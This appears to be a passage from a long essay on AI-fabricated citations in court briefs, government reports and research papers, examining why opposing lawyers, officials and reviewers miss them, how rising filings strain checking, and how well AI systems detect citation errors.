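In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court found the appeal frivolous and fined the appellant's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, for fabricated quotations and citations. It refused to award fees to the respondents, who "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations". The respondents had answered the appeal on its merits. Each citation mattered little to them, since a lawyer can defeat a hopeless argument without reading the cases it cites.

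The respondents still lost out by not checking the citations. Besides refusing the fees, the court remarked that the fake authorities would have justified striking out the opening brief or dismissing the appeal. It decided the merits because the respondents had argued them. A check might therefore have ended the appeal sooner, but the respondents could not have known this without checking.

Low stakes are a less convincing explanation in *Nuvola v. Wright*, decided in Minneapolis in November 2025. The defendant's lawyer cited nonexistent cases to support a motion to send the dispute to arbitration. Judge Laurie Miller discovered the fabrications after the hearing by looking up the key cases the lawyers had cited. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted not reviewing the cases the other side had cited.

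Habit may be the better explanation. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers did invent cases before AI tools, but very rarely. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only if they looked questionable or supported something unusual. That was sensible when almost every citation was real. A lawyer who still does this may not have noticed that fabricated citations are now more common, and has not necessarily decided to leave the checking to others.

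Fabricated citations can go unreported even when two parties oppose the side that filed them. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had allegedly tripped on a loose sidewalk brick sued the city and the owner of the adjoining property. She lost, and her lawyer appealed with a brief that cited at least three apparently nonexistent cases and misrepresented the law in ten others, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Neither defendant reported the errors. The appeal judges found them while preparing for the hearing in 2026 and asked both defendants' lawyers to explain.

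The property owner's lawyer had not noticed that the brief misstated the law. The city's lawyer had read the brief but concentrated on prior written notice, which concerned the city's own liability. She told the judges that the errors, which were in another part of the brief, were "not our issue". This is not quite free-riding, because she did not say she was counting on the owner's lawyer to check. But if an error harms only one of two allies, the other has no reason of its own to look for it. That leaves the checking to one lawyer, who in this case missed the errors. Both defendants won the appeal anyway, so the oversight did their clients little harm.

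*Jimenez-Fogarty* is closer to textbook free-riding. The plaintiff cited many nonexistent cases against several defendants. Two defendants pointed this out in a joint reply, which led the judge to demand an explanation. A third defendant, whose reply had not mentioned the fakes, then filed a brief supporting sanctions and asked the plaintiff to pay its fees. In April 2026 the judge refused, because nothing showed that the third defendant's lawyer had spent any particular amount of time on the fabrications. One check had been enough to protect all three defendants, as with any best-shot good, but the third was not paid for the other two defendants' work.

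Government lawyers also miss fabricated citations. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, about half the cases cited in the petitioner's brief either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case. The judges fined the petitioner's lawyer $5,000. They also told the government's lawyer that the government could have been more diligent and that its brief would have been stronger if it had addressed the fabrications. Two months earlier, in *Dec v. Mullin*, the same court wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch similar errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

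A lawyer who trusts a citation because it is already in circulation can end up repeating a fake one. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a man in California sued his former partner for shared custody of a pet dog. Her lawyer had cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the request. His lawyer replied without questioning them, and later gave the trial court a proposed order that cited both as if they were real. The court adopted it. Each appearance made the fake cases look better established.

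He then appealed, arguing that the trial court had relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the point, or lost the right to raise it, because his lawyer had not objected at the time and had herself submitted the order containing the fakes. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because doing so would have excused her breach of her duty to verify the citations.

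Lawyers look for weaknesses in an opponent's brief, but they generally assume that a judge has quoted earlier cases correctly. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion with errors of the kind AI systems make. Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) reports that before he withdrew it, lawyers in a similar case against another drug company had cited it as authority. A party that benefits from such an opinion has no reason to question it, and the other side may look only for ways to distinguish the case.

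Judges rely on lawyers in much the same way. At the *Landberg* hearing, Presiding Justice Hector LaSalle said that when he turned to the defendants' briefs after finding the suspicious citations, he "expected to see something". A judge may conclude that citations are sound if the opposing lawyer doesn't challenge them, while the lawyer may have assumed that the judge would look them up. The judges in *Landberg* did look up the citations, but the trial judge in *Torres Campos* did not.

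### Must a lawyer check the other side's citations?

*Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, explains why the law professor Eugene Volokh at first thought that lawyers need not look up everything an opponent cites. If a case is critical to the opponent's argument, a lawyer will want to read it anyway and will find out if it doesn't exist. But many citations support minor points that nobody disputes. Software can check these in bulk, but someone must then examine each error it reports, rule out typing mistakes, and write up the result, all at the client's expense.

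Judges have responded partly by disputing how much work it takes to check citations. In *Nuvola*, Judge Miller noted that Westlaw has a tool that quickly lists the authorities in either side's brief, although she had found the fakes by looking up the cases herself. She wrote that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, which includes "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side", and that the court should not be the last line of defence.

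They also answer that more is at stake than the client's interests. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal judge in Texas encouraged lawyers to report an opponent's fabricated citations because otherwise "the risk is too great that such errors will persist undetected". A federal judge in Mississippi quoted that passage in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*. Judge Miller added that common law, in which courts build on earlier decisions, depends on citations to real cases.

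Volokh and the judges can both be right, because he counts what a check is worth to one client and they count what it is worth to everyone who relies on the courts. The difference matters most for minor citations. If a brief cites an invented case for a principle that really is law, the fake may not change the outcome, so the opposing client gains little from exposing it. But a later court may still repeat the citation. Exposing it therefore benefits the public, and the judges want the opposing client to pay for that.

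Volokh has since changed his advice because he now sees that judges get annoyed with lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations, which gives those lawyers a reason of their own to check. He did not find a mistake in his reasoning about costs. He doubts that courts will punish lawyers for missing fakes, but he recommends that anyone with Westlaw run its analysis tool on both sides' filings.

Wilkinson objects to sanctioning lawyers over a faulty brief they did not sign when their own submissions are accurate, which he calls "somewhat of a slippery slope". The main federal rule on court filings makes lawyers responsible for what they submit, and the bar association's model rule on candour forbids them to make false statements to a court. He thinks neither rule should apply to a lawyer who did not sign the brief and said nothing untrue. The UIC Law Library likewise notes that lawyers must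 report substantial misconduct they know about, but have no general duty to investigate everything opposing counsel files.

April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, replies that lawyers' existing duty to represent their clients zealously includes carefully reading the cases an opponent relies on, which will reveal any that do not exist. Her argument is strongest for cases that matter to the dispute, which Volokh would have read anyway. It doesn't clearly cover a string of references for a point that both sides accept. However, the property owner's lawyer in *Landberg* promised, after the judges rebuked him, to check every case, including those cited only for general principles.

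So far, the courts' decisions have mostly been consistent with Wilkinson's position. The judges in *Nuvola* and *Elizondo* criticised the opposing lawyers but said their conduct did not merit sanctions. The court in *Noland* withheld a payment. The court in *Torres Campos* imposed a more serious loss, but the lawyer there had put the fake citations into her own proposed order, so even a rule limited to a lawyer's own filings would have covered her.

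Wilkinson's caution has a practical reason as well as a moral one. If courts punished lawyers for overlooking an opponent's fabricated citations, a lawyer who noticed one late in a case might keep quiet to avoid questions about the delay. Refusing fees carries less of that risk, because a lawyer who reports a fabrication late loses nothing by doing so and may still recover some costs. It also has less effect on lawyers who never expected a fee award. Many litigants would struggle to meet a stricter duty to check the other side's citations. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI systems invent cases.

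## Who finds errors in AI-written reports and papers that many people use?

Government reports and scientific papers usually have many readers who want them to be right but nobody whose job is to attack them, whereas a legal brief has an opponent who gains if it fails. These readers are like the ten states that all want an accurate forecast, except that the readers never meet and seldom know who else has read the text closely.

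### Three government reports

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered a 237-page report dated 4 July 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department needed the report to decide what to fix, and the report mattered even more to people whose benefits the system could cancel.

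Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. According to *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025), he read the report in early August after seeing press coverage of it. He didn't recognise the books it cited, so he asked colleagues about them. One book was supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, but its title lay outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge then emailed a newspaper. Emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist's questions reached officials on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

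Deloitte later said that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Its chief executive admitted in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025) that the firm had not followed its own review procedures. The department had a financial reason to look for errors itself, because the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587, was for a report of professional quality. But it apparently relied on Deloitte to carry out those procedures, and it demanded the money back only after the journalist's enquiry.

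Rudge did not stand to gain any such payment. Above the Law's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report* quotes him as saying that an invented quotation from a judge was "bigger than academics' egos", because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

On 22 May 2025, a 14-member US commission that included Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health. The heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency were also members, and could have asked their own scientists to check it. Reporters from the news site NOTUS spent five days on the report's 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. A week after the release, they reported that seven of the sources did not appear to exist.

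NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* shows how useful it is to ask researchers whether a report cites them correctly. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper listed under her name. Other researchers said the report described their work incorrectly. One sleep study, cited as evidence about children, had tested college students. A review cited as showing that therapy works at least as well as medication had not examined therapy. These researchers immediately recognised errors that other people could find only by reading the studies.

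The White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI, though experts saw signs of it, according to *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025). A corrected version released the same day replaced five of the seven nonexistent studies with completely different references, according to *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025).

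The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities, on 28 August 2025. Two education professors led the work, which took 18 months and cost $755,000. Fifteen days after the release, the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 of the plan's sources did not exist. One was a 2008 film that a university style guide had invented to show students how to format a citation, according to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025).

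Many people had contributed to the accord, including several committees and thousands of residents, so it was hard to establish who had added the fake sources, let alone who should have caught them. The two professors said they could "only assume that it happened with government", according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The education minister at first insisted that nobody had used AI. After an election, the department called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and hired an outside firm to check every reference.

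Josh Lepawsky, who represented the faculty union, left before the final draft. He told the radio station VOCM that the union withdrew because the government seemed to have decided many of the conclusions in advance. If he had stayed, he would have had a reason to read that draft sceptically, though not necessarily to look up its references.

A reader could have found a fake in either North American report without checking every reference. In one, seven of the 522 citations were fake, so someone who looked up 50 at random had about an even chance of finding at least one. The Canadian minister counted 15 fakes among 450 sources in the other, so 20 random lookups would have given the same chance. Unless they were unlucky, the people who handled these drafts cannot have looked up many references.

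Deloitte, the American health department and the Canadian minister all said that the errors did not affect the substance of their reports. They may be right, since a conclusion that still stands after its source is removed probably never depended on that source. But readers had taken those sources as evidence, and some of the errors misstated what real studies had found. Corrections also need checking. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review of the Australian report, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), in September 2025, but the report needed further corrections in February 2026.

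### What the finders had to gain

Other errors stayed public for longer. Deloitte also wrote a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly $1.6 million and which the province published in May 2025. In November, after the trouble over the Education Accord, the local newsroom The Independent found at least four false citations in the plan (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*).

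The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on business uses of AI in June 2026, eight months after publishing it. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others had said that the report's claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the report and attributed the errors to AI.

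| Text | Who could have checked it first | Who exposed the errors | Time until exposure | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | Deloitte and the department | An academic, through a newspaper | 7 weeks | Accurate law for the academic, a story for the newspaper |
| US children's health report | The commission and its agencies | Reporters | 1 week | A story |
| Newfoundland education plan | Its leaders, committees and government | Reporters | 15 days | A story |
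| Newfoundland health plan | Deloitte and the department | Reporters | About 6 months | A story |
| KPMG report | KPMG | Organisations it described, and GPTZero | About 8 months | A corrected record, and publicity for GPTZero |

Journalists are partly exempt from the free-rider problem because the first to publish a finding gets the credit, even though everyone else can then use it. They get more credit when the author is prominent, so a national report attracts their checking and a municipal traffic study may not. The people cited can easily recognize false references to their own work. Keyes could tell immediately that a paper under her name was false, but only after somebody showed it to her.

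Political opponents did not find the errors in any of the four government cases, although opposition politicians in Australia and Canada used them afterwards. Opponents had a lot to gain from embarrassing the government, but they may have expected to do so by attacking the recommendations. A lawsuit gives opponents a stronger reason to examine the evidence itself. In 2026 a federal judge found that the American health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

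Like the court cases, these reports cannot show how often anyone catches such errors. They also don't show that journalists catch more of them than officials do, because an official who removes a fabricated reference from a draft rarely announces it.

### Papers that reviewers had passed

Scientific papers, unlike most reports, have outside reviewers assigned to find faults. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each after review by three to five experts. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of them and found 100 fabricated citations in 53, or about 1 percent of the papers scanned. Those 53 papers were accepted with these citations after at least 159 expert reviews.

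*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 citations. Two thirds were entirely made up, and about a quarter mixed true and false details, such as real co-authors with a title they never wrote. In four, the link or identifier led to a real but different paper. Ansari argues that reviewers missed the citations because they looked plausible. That may be true of some, but one named its author as "Firstname Lastname", which a reviewer could have questioned without looking it up. A simpler explanation is that reviewers didn't read the reference lists. Ansari had no record of what reviewers did, and the sample leaves out any fakes they caught before acceptance.

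Other fields show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fabricated references at a large computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

In the largest count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in several databases and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. This avoids counting every obscure book or misprint as a fabrication. They estimate that 2025 papers on three preprint servers and in the biomedical archive PubMed Central contain 146,932 fabricated citations, assuming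 that the trend up to August continued.

A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations across 2,810 papers in PubMed Central, as summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that many in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap may arise because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identification number, which an invented paper may well lack. Both studies found a steep increase. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers containing a fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

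Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85 percent of the fabricated citations were still there. This comes closer to a detection rate than anything in the news, because the sample began with flawed manuscripts, whether or not anyone had noticed the flaws. It leaves out papers that journals rejected, and authors may have dropped some of the other 15 percent for unrelated reasons. On arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators screen submissions but do not audit references, an estimated 79 percent got through.

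Papers by larger teams had much lower rates of fabricated citations, the opposite of what one might expect if co-authors left checking to each other. This fits the experiments in which large groups almost always had a volunteer. But it is weak evidence that larger teams do better because someone is more likely to check, since they may also have more experienced members or use AI differently.

A fabricated citation also becomes harder to catch after it is published. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works listed in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them. A reviewer who searches for one of these titles will find it listed, just as lawyers could briefly find *Varghese* in Westlaw.

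### When a reader should ignore, trust or verify

Failing to check a paper is not always careless. *AI-Augmented Research* derives a rule from the payoffs described earlier, where ρ is the probability that a paper is correct, V is the gain from using a correct one, D is the damage from using a wrong one, and c is the cost of verifying it. A reader should

- ignore the paper if ρ is below c/V,
- trust it if ρ is at least 1 − c/D,
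- verify it if ρ lies between these two values.

Below the first threshold, the paper is so unlikely to be correct that looking for a usable result isn't worthwhile. Above the second, the expected damage from trusting the paper, (1 − ρ)D, is too small to justify a check.

Suppose an official would gain $100,000 from using a correct report and lose $200,000 from using a wrong one, and that a check costs $10,000. The official should ignore reports with less than a 10 percent chance of being correct, trust those with at least a 95 percent chance, and verify the rest. If a check costs $40,000, the range worth verifying shrinks to between 40 and 80 percent. The range disappears when a check costs about $67,000, which is VD/(V + D), where V is the gain and D is the loss. Above that cost, the official should check nothing and trust any report that is at least two-thirds likely to be correct. In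 the model, the cost of a check rises when more papers compete for the same readers' attention.

A sensible reader therefore doesn't check work from a well-known consulting firm or a leading conference. If the official thinks a report is 97 percent likely to be correct, the expected damage is $6,000, so a $10,000 check isn't worthwhile for that official. As with the ten states, the check may still be worth its cost to everyone who relies on the report, taken together. The model leaves out this shared benefit because, in it, each reader decides alone and doesn't pass on the result.

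The rule helps explain why an official might not redo Deloitte's analysis, but it is less helpful in explaining why nobody looked up a book title. A lookup costs a few dollars, so skipping it makes sense only if the reader thinks invented references are extremely unlikely or harmless. Officials and reviewers may still believe this out of habit, like the lawyers who checked only citations that looked odd.

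### One summary, one error

Readers who lack time for a whole literature can ask an AI to summarise it. In the model, the summary reports whichever answer most papers give. A share s of the papers copies the answer of one AI system. The authors of the others work independently, and each is right with probability q. When the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are the independent ones that got it right, a share of (1 − s)q. The summary is then correct only if that share is more than half, which requires

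s < 1 − 1/(2q)

If independent papers are right 80 percent of the time, the summary stays right as long as fewer than 37.5 percent of papers copy the AI's wrong answer. When 30 percent copy it, 56 percent of the literature is still right, and so is the summary. When 40 percent copy it, only 48 percent is right, and the summary repeats the AI's mistake.

Everyone who reads that summary then makes the same mistake. If nine readers each relied on a different independent paper with 80 percent accuracy, they would usually disagree about something, but the majority would be right 98 percent of the time. If all nine read one summary that repeats an AI with the same accuracy, they will be right only 80 percent of the time. They will also agree with each other even when the answer is wrong, so comparing answers or taking a vote won't reveal the mistake.

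AI reviewers could make this worse. If they accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only half of those that disagree, the limit in the example falls from 37.5 percent to about 17 percent, because the rejected papers could have corrected the mistake. *AI-Augmented Research* therefore suggests drawing summaries from preprints that no reviewer has filtered. Both limits depend on all AI-written papers giving the same answer. If only 60 percent of them copy it and the rest are as good as independent work, the 37.5 percent limit rises to 62.5 percent.

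### Summaries of what people said

Public consultations increasingly produce more comments than officials can read, so officials are tempted to use AI summaries. The likely error in such a summary is an omission, which can be found only by someone who knows what the participants said, not by checking a library catalogue.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 AI models summarized American participants' written opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. A model trained on people's ratings of summaries then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

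All 18 models represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the other question. When the researchers split opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so neither chance nor group size explains the larger gaps. The 0.08 gap is about as large as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. However, the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the exact sizes are uncertain.

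The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual reasoning, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models also represented these opinions less well, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. People with unusual arguments typically did not realise this, so they would have had no special reason to suspect that a summary had left their arguments out.

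The participants never compared a summary with what they had written. A separate group of 4,500 people rated the summaries used to train the scoring model, each after writing their own opinion on the same question. The study therefore shows that AI summaries underrepresent minority views, but it didn't test whether the people who hold those views would notice or object. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for testing the quality of a deliberation as well as users' satisfaction with it. One such test could check whether participants recognise their own views in a summary.

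Free-riding should be weaker here than with fabricated citations, because a participant who finds their own point in the summary learns nothing about anyone else's, so one person's check does not replace another's. Each of ten delegations negotiating a treaty would have good reason to look for its own position in an AI-written joint statement. But in a consultation with thousands of participants, each person has little influence on the result and may never open the summary, and an official who has read only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

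## What happens to checking when output multiplies?

Lawyers, judges and reviewers have a fixed number of hours, and AI lets other people send them more and more text, so even an opponent with a strong reason to look for errors can run out of time. Officials faced with thousands of consultation comments have the same problem.

### Sixty hours a month

Suppose a filing has 30 citations and each takes six minutes to look up, so a full check takes three hours. A lawyer with 60 hours a month for this work can fully check 20 filings. If 80 arrive in a month, the lawyer can look up only 600 of their 2,400 citations.

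The chance of catching any one fabricated citation then falls from 100 percent to 25, but the number caught may not fall. If one filing in twenty contains a fake, a lawyer with 20 filings catches one a month and misses none. With 80 filings, the same lawyer still catches one on average but misses three. The number of undetected fakes could therefore be growing even when the count of known ones is steady, as it was in Charlotin's database in early 2026, although better AI would also keep that count down.

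The lawyer can choose which quarter to check. Reading 20 filings in full and ignoring the other 60 gives a 25 percent chance of catching any given faulty filing, however many fake citations it contains. Looking up seven or eight random citations in every filing also gives a 25 percent chance if the filing contains one fake, but 59 percent if it contains three and 85 percent if it contains six. After finding one fake, the lawyer can check the rest of that filing. Spot checks are therefore most likely to catch people who file unedited AI drafts full of errors.

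The lawyer could instead start with the citations that could decide the case. If each filing has six of these, checking them all takes 48 hours, which leaves 12 hours to check 120 of the 1,920 minor ones. The lawyer will catch any fake among the decisive citations and has about a 6 percent chance of catching a fake anywhere else. If fakes are equally likely anywhere, the lawyer still catches a quarter of them, including those that matter most to the client. Later courts may still copy the fakes that remain.

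These figures assume that a lookup is enough. If the lawyer has to read each case to see whether it supports the argument, and each takes half an hour, a full check of one filing takes 15 hours. Sixty hours then cover only four of the 80 filings.

If each new lawsuit brings in a new defendant with a lawyer, the number of checkers grows along with the number of filings. But a bank or government department that people sue repeatedly has to hire more lawyers to keep up. Courts have even less room to expand, since only Congress can create more federal judgeships, as Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*.

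### More people suing without a lawyer

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million American federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.33 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their share was 22.3 percent. They filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after the release, up 55 percent from 4,152, while filings by lawyers fell 3 percent.

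Shah and Levy found a similar rise and also counted docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing, over the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average case involving a self-represented litigant produced 23.3 entries, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. There were also more such cases, so total entries per court were up 158 percent. Not every entry contains citations, but if the material to check grew in proportion, a court that once had just enough time to check all of it could now check only 39 percent.

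Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, so the study scored 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, on three features common in AI writing: even sentence lengths, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. These high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other complaints from the same period, so a checker has more to look up.

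Among the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of those with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered the complaint (48 percent compared with 39 percent). In some of the flagged cases that ended this early, no opposing lawyer may have looked up the citations, which leaves checking them to the court.

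The gap in dismissals doesn't show that AI makes a complaint worse. Plaintiffs who use it may differ from those who don't, and flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before. Cohen-Sasson suggests that when a complaint becomes easier to write, people may file weaker cases they would once have dropped. Some flagged complaints probably involved no AI, since a few filed before ChatGPT's release also scored above the threshold. Many recent cases are still pending, and their outcomes could change the comparison.

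The study doesn't prove that AI caused the rise in filings either. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so there are no similar courts without it to compare. The increase remained after Cohen-Sasson allowed for the court district, the type of case and the pandemic. It was gradual, which fits more people learning to use AI, but also fits any other cause that grew stronger after 2022. Shah and Levy also say they have not identified a causal effect.

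Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other causes: growing household debt and the retreat of federal agencies from enforcing the law. Debt fits the data less well, because people who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, and in Shah and Levy's data the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled while the number of self-represented defendants fell. Weaker enforcement could lead people to file their own lawsuits, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration that the response cites as a cause.

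The response also challenges Shah and Levy's software for detecting AI-written text, because the benchmark they cite for its accuracy did not cover legal documents. The software flagged AI text in 18 percent of sampled complaints from early 2026 but in only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of the 18 percent.

### More citations to less familiar cases

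AI can also add to the work of checking each document. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a fabrication rate of 6.57 percent, compared with 1.23 percent in mid-2024. The rise was too large to be explained by chance, although both rates were far below the roughly 25 percent of the early GPT-3.5 models.

Newer models also cited more cases in each document, and less familiar ones. Half of the citations from GPT-3.5 were to cases that courts and lawyers had cited more than 500 times. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105 times. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case but will have to look up an obscure one, which is also more likely to be missing from free databases. If a model halves its error rate but cites twice as many cases, each document contains as many fakes as before and takes twice as long to check.

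A lower error rate also means that spot checks catch a smaller share of faulty drafts. If each filing has 30 citations and errors occur independently, 87 percent of unedited drafts from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one fake citation. Checking seven or eight citations in each draft would catch about 46 percent of the faulty ones. At the mid-2024 error rate, 31 percent of drafts would contain a fake, but the same checks would catch 29 percent of those, because most faulty drafts would contain only one fake.

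These rates don't cover models released in 2026. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models can supply citations without looking anything up. According to its summary, even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 on the citation-retrieval task. Reliable drafting therefore probably depends on giving the model a database to search, which many people who draft with a free chatbot may not do.

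### How well AI checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements, most of them wrong, about what real cases had decided. The AI checkers had to mark every error and could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

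GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4 percent, meaning that it marked 84.4 percent of the errors. Its precision was only 40.8 percent, meaning that fewer than half of the passages it marked were errors. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5, this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0 percent. The formula gives more weight to the lower of the two numbers, so a checker cannot score well by marking everything. In excerpts with 100 errors, GPT-5 would find 84 of them and raise about 122 false alarms.

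A newer system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model, had a recall of 62.8 percent, a precision of 76.1 percent and an F1 of 68.8 percent. It would find 63 of the 100 errors and raise about 20 false alarms. Liu and colleagues rank it first on F1, but a lawyer might prefer GPT-5, which misses fewer errors.

That choice depends on how much time the lawyer has to review the citations the AI marks. Suppose 24 of the 2,400 citations in the 80 filings are wrong, and each marked citation takes six minutes to review. Only 1% of the citations would then be wrong, compared with about a quarter in the test set, so a much larger share of the marks would be false alarms in ordinary filings than in the test. The table assumes each system catches the same share of errors, and marks the same share of correct citations, as it did in the test.

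| Method | False alarms | Time to review all marks | Errors found in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lookups by hand | None | No marks | 6 of 24 |
| GPT-5 | About 950 | 97 hours | 13 of 24 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | About 150 | 17 hours | 17 of 24 |

GPT-5 marks 20 of the 24 errors, but the lawyer doesn't have time to review all its false alarms. Claude Code marks only 15. The lawyer can review all of its marks in 17 hours and spend the other 43 looking up unmarked citations, which should turn up about two more errors. With no limit on time, GPT-5 would be the better choice. These figures are rough, but either system would be a large improvement on random lookups.

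At $400 an hour, clearing GPT-5's false alarms would cost about $38,000, and clearing Claude Code's about $6,000. Some of these false alarms are real cases missing from CourtListener. The test included 132 citations to such cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent. Confirming that such a case exists may require a commercial database, where a single search can cost up to $100. A lawyer who reports a flagged citation to the judge without checking it may wrongly accuse an opponent of inventing a case.

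How many errors a system finds also depends on the type of error.

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| The quotation is altered | 95% | 72% |
| The brief misstates what the case decided | 83% | 66% |

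The results for nonexistent cases are probably too favourable, because Liu and colleagues created them by citing series of law reports that do not exist, whereas the cases ChatGPT invents usually look more plausible. The mismatched names are a fairer test because each name and reference was real on its own, and GPT-5 caught all of those too. Both systems did badly on page numbers, largely because free copies of court opinions often lack the official numbering.

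AI checkers can also reach limits. GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as running a search or opening an opinion, and it reached that limit in 29.5 percent of excerpts, although the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. The system still found more than ten genuine typing errors that the lawyers who wrote the original briefs had missed.

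### Why production may outpace checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap between producing work and checking it will keep growing across the whole economy. In slightly simplified form, their model sets the two costs as follows:

cost of producing = H / (K × A)

cost of checking = w × t / S

The cost of producing the work depends on the complexity of the task (H), computing power (K) and the knowledge available to the AI (A). The cost of checking it depends on an expert's wage (w), how long an error takes to become apparent (t) and the expert's experience (S). Doubling computing power halves the cost of producing the work but doesn't change the cost of checking it.

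The time t matters because whoever approves the work stays responsible for it until people learn whether it was right. A search for the nonexistent glacier survey exposes that error within minutes. If the river forecast is too high because of the unusually wet decade, the states may not find out for many years. In the model, that long wait makes vouching for the forecast a large burden, even if reading it takes only a week.

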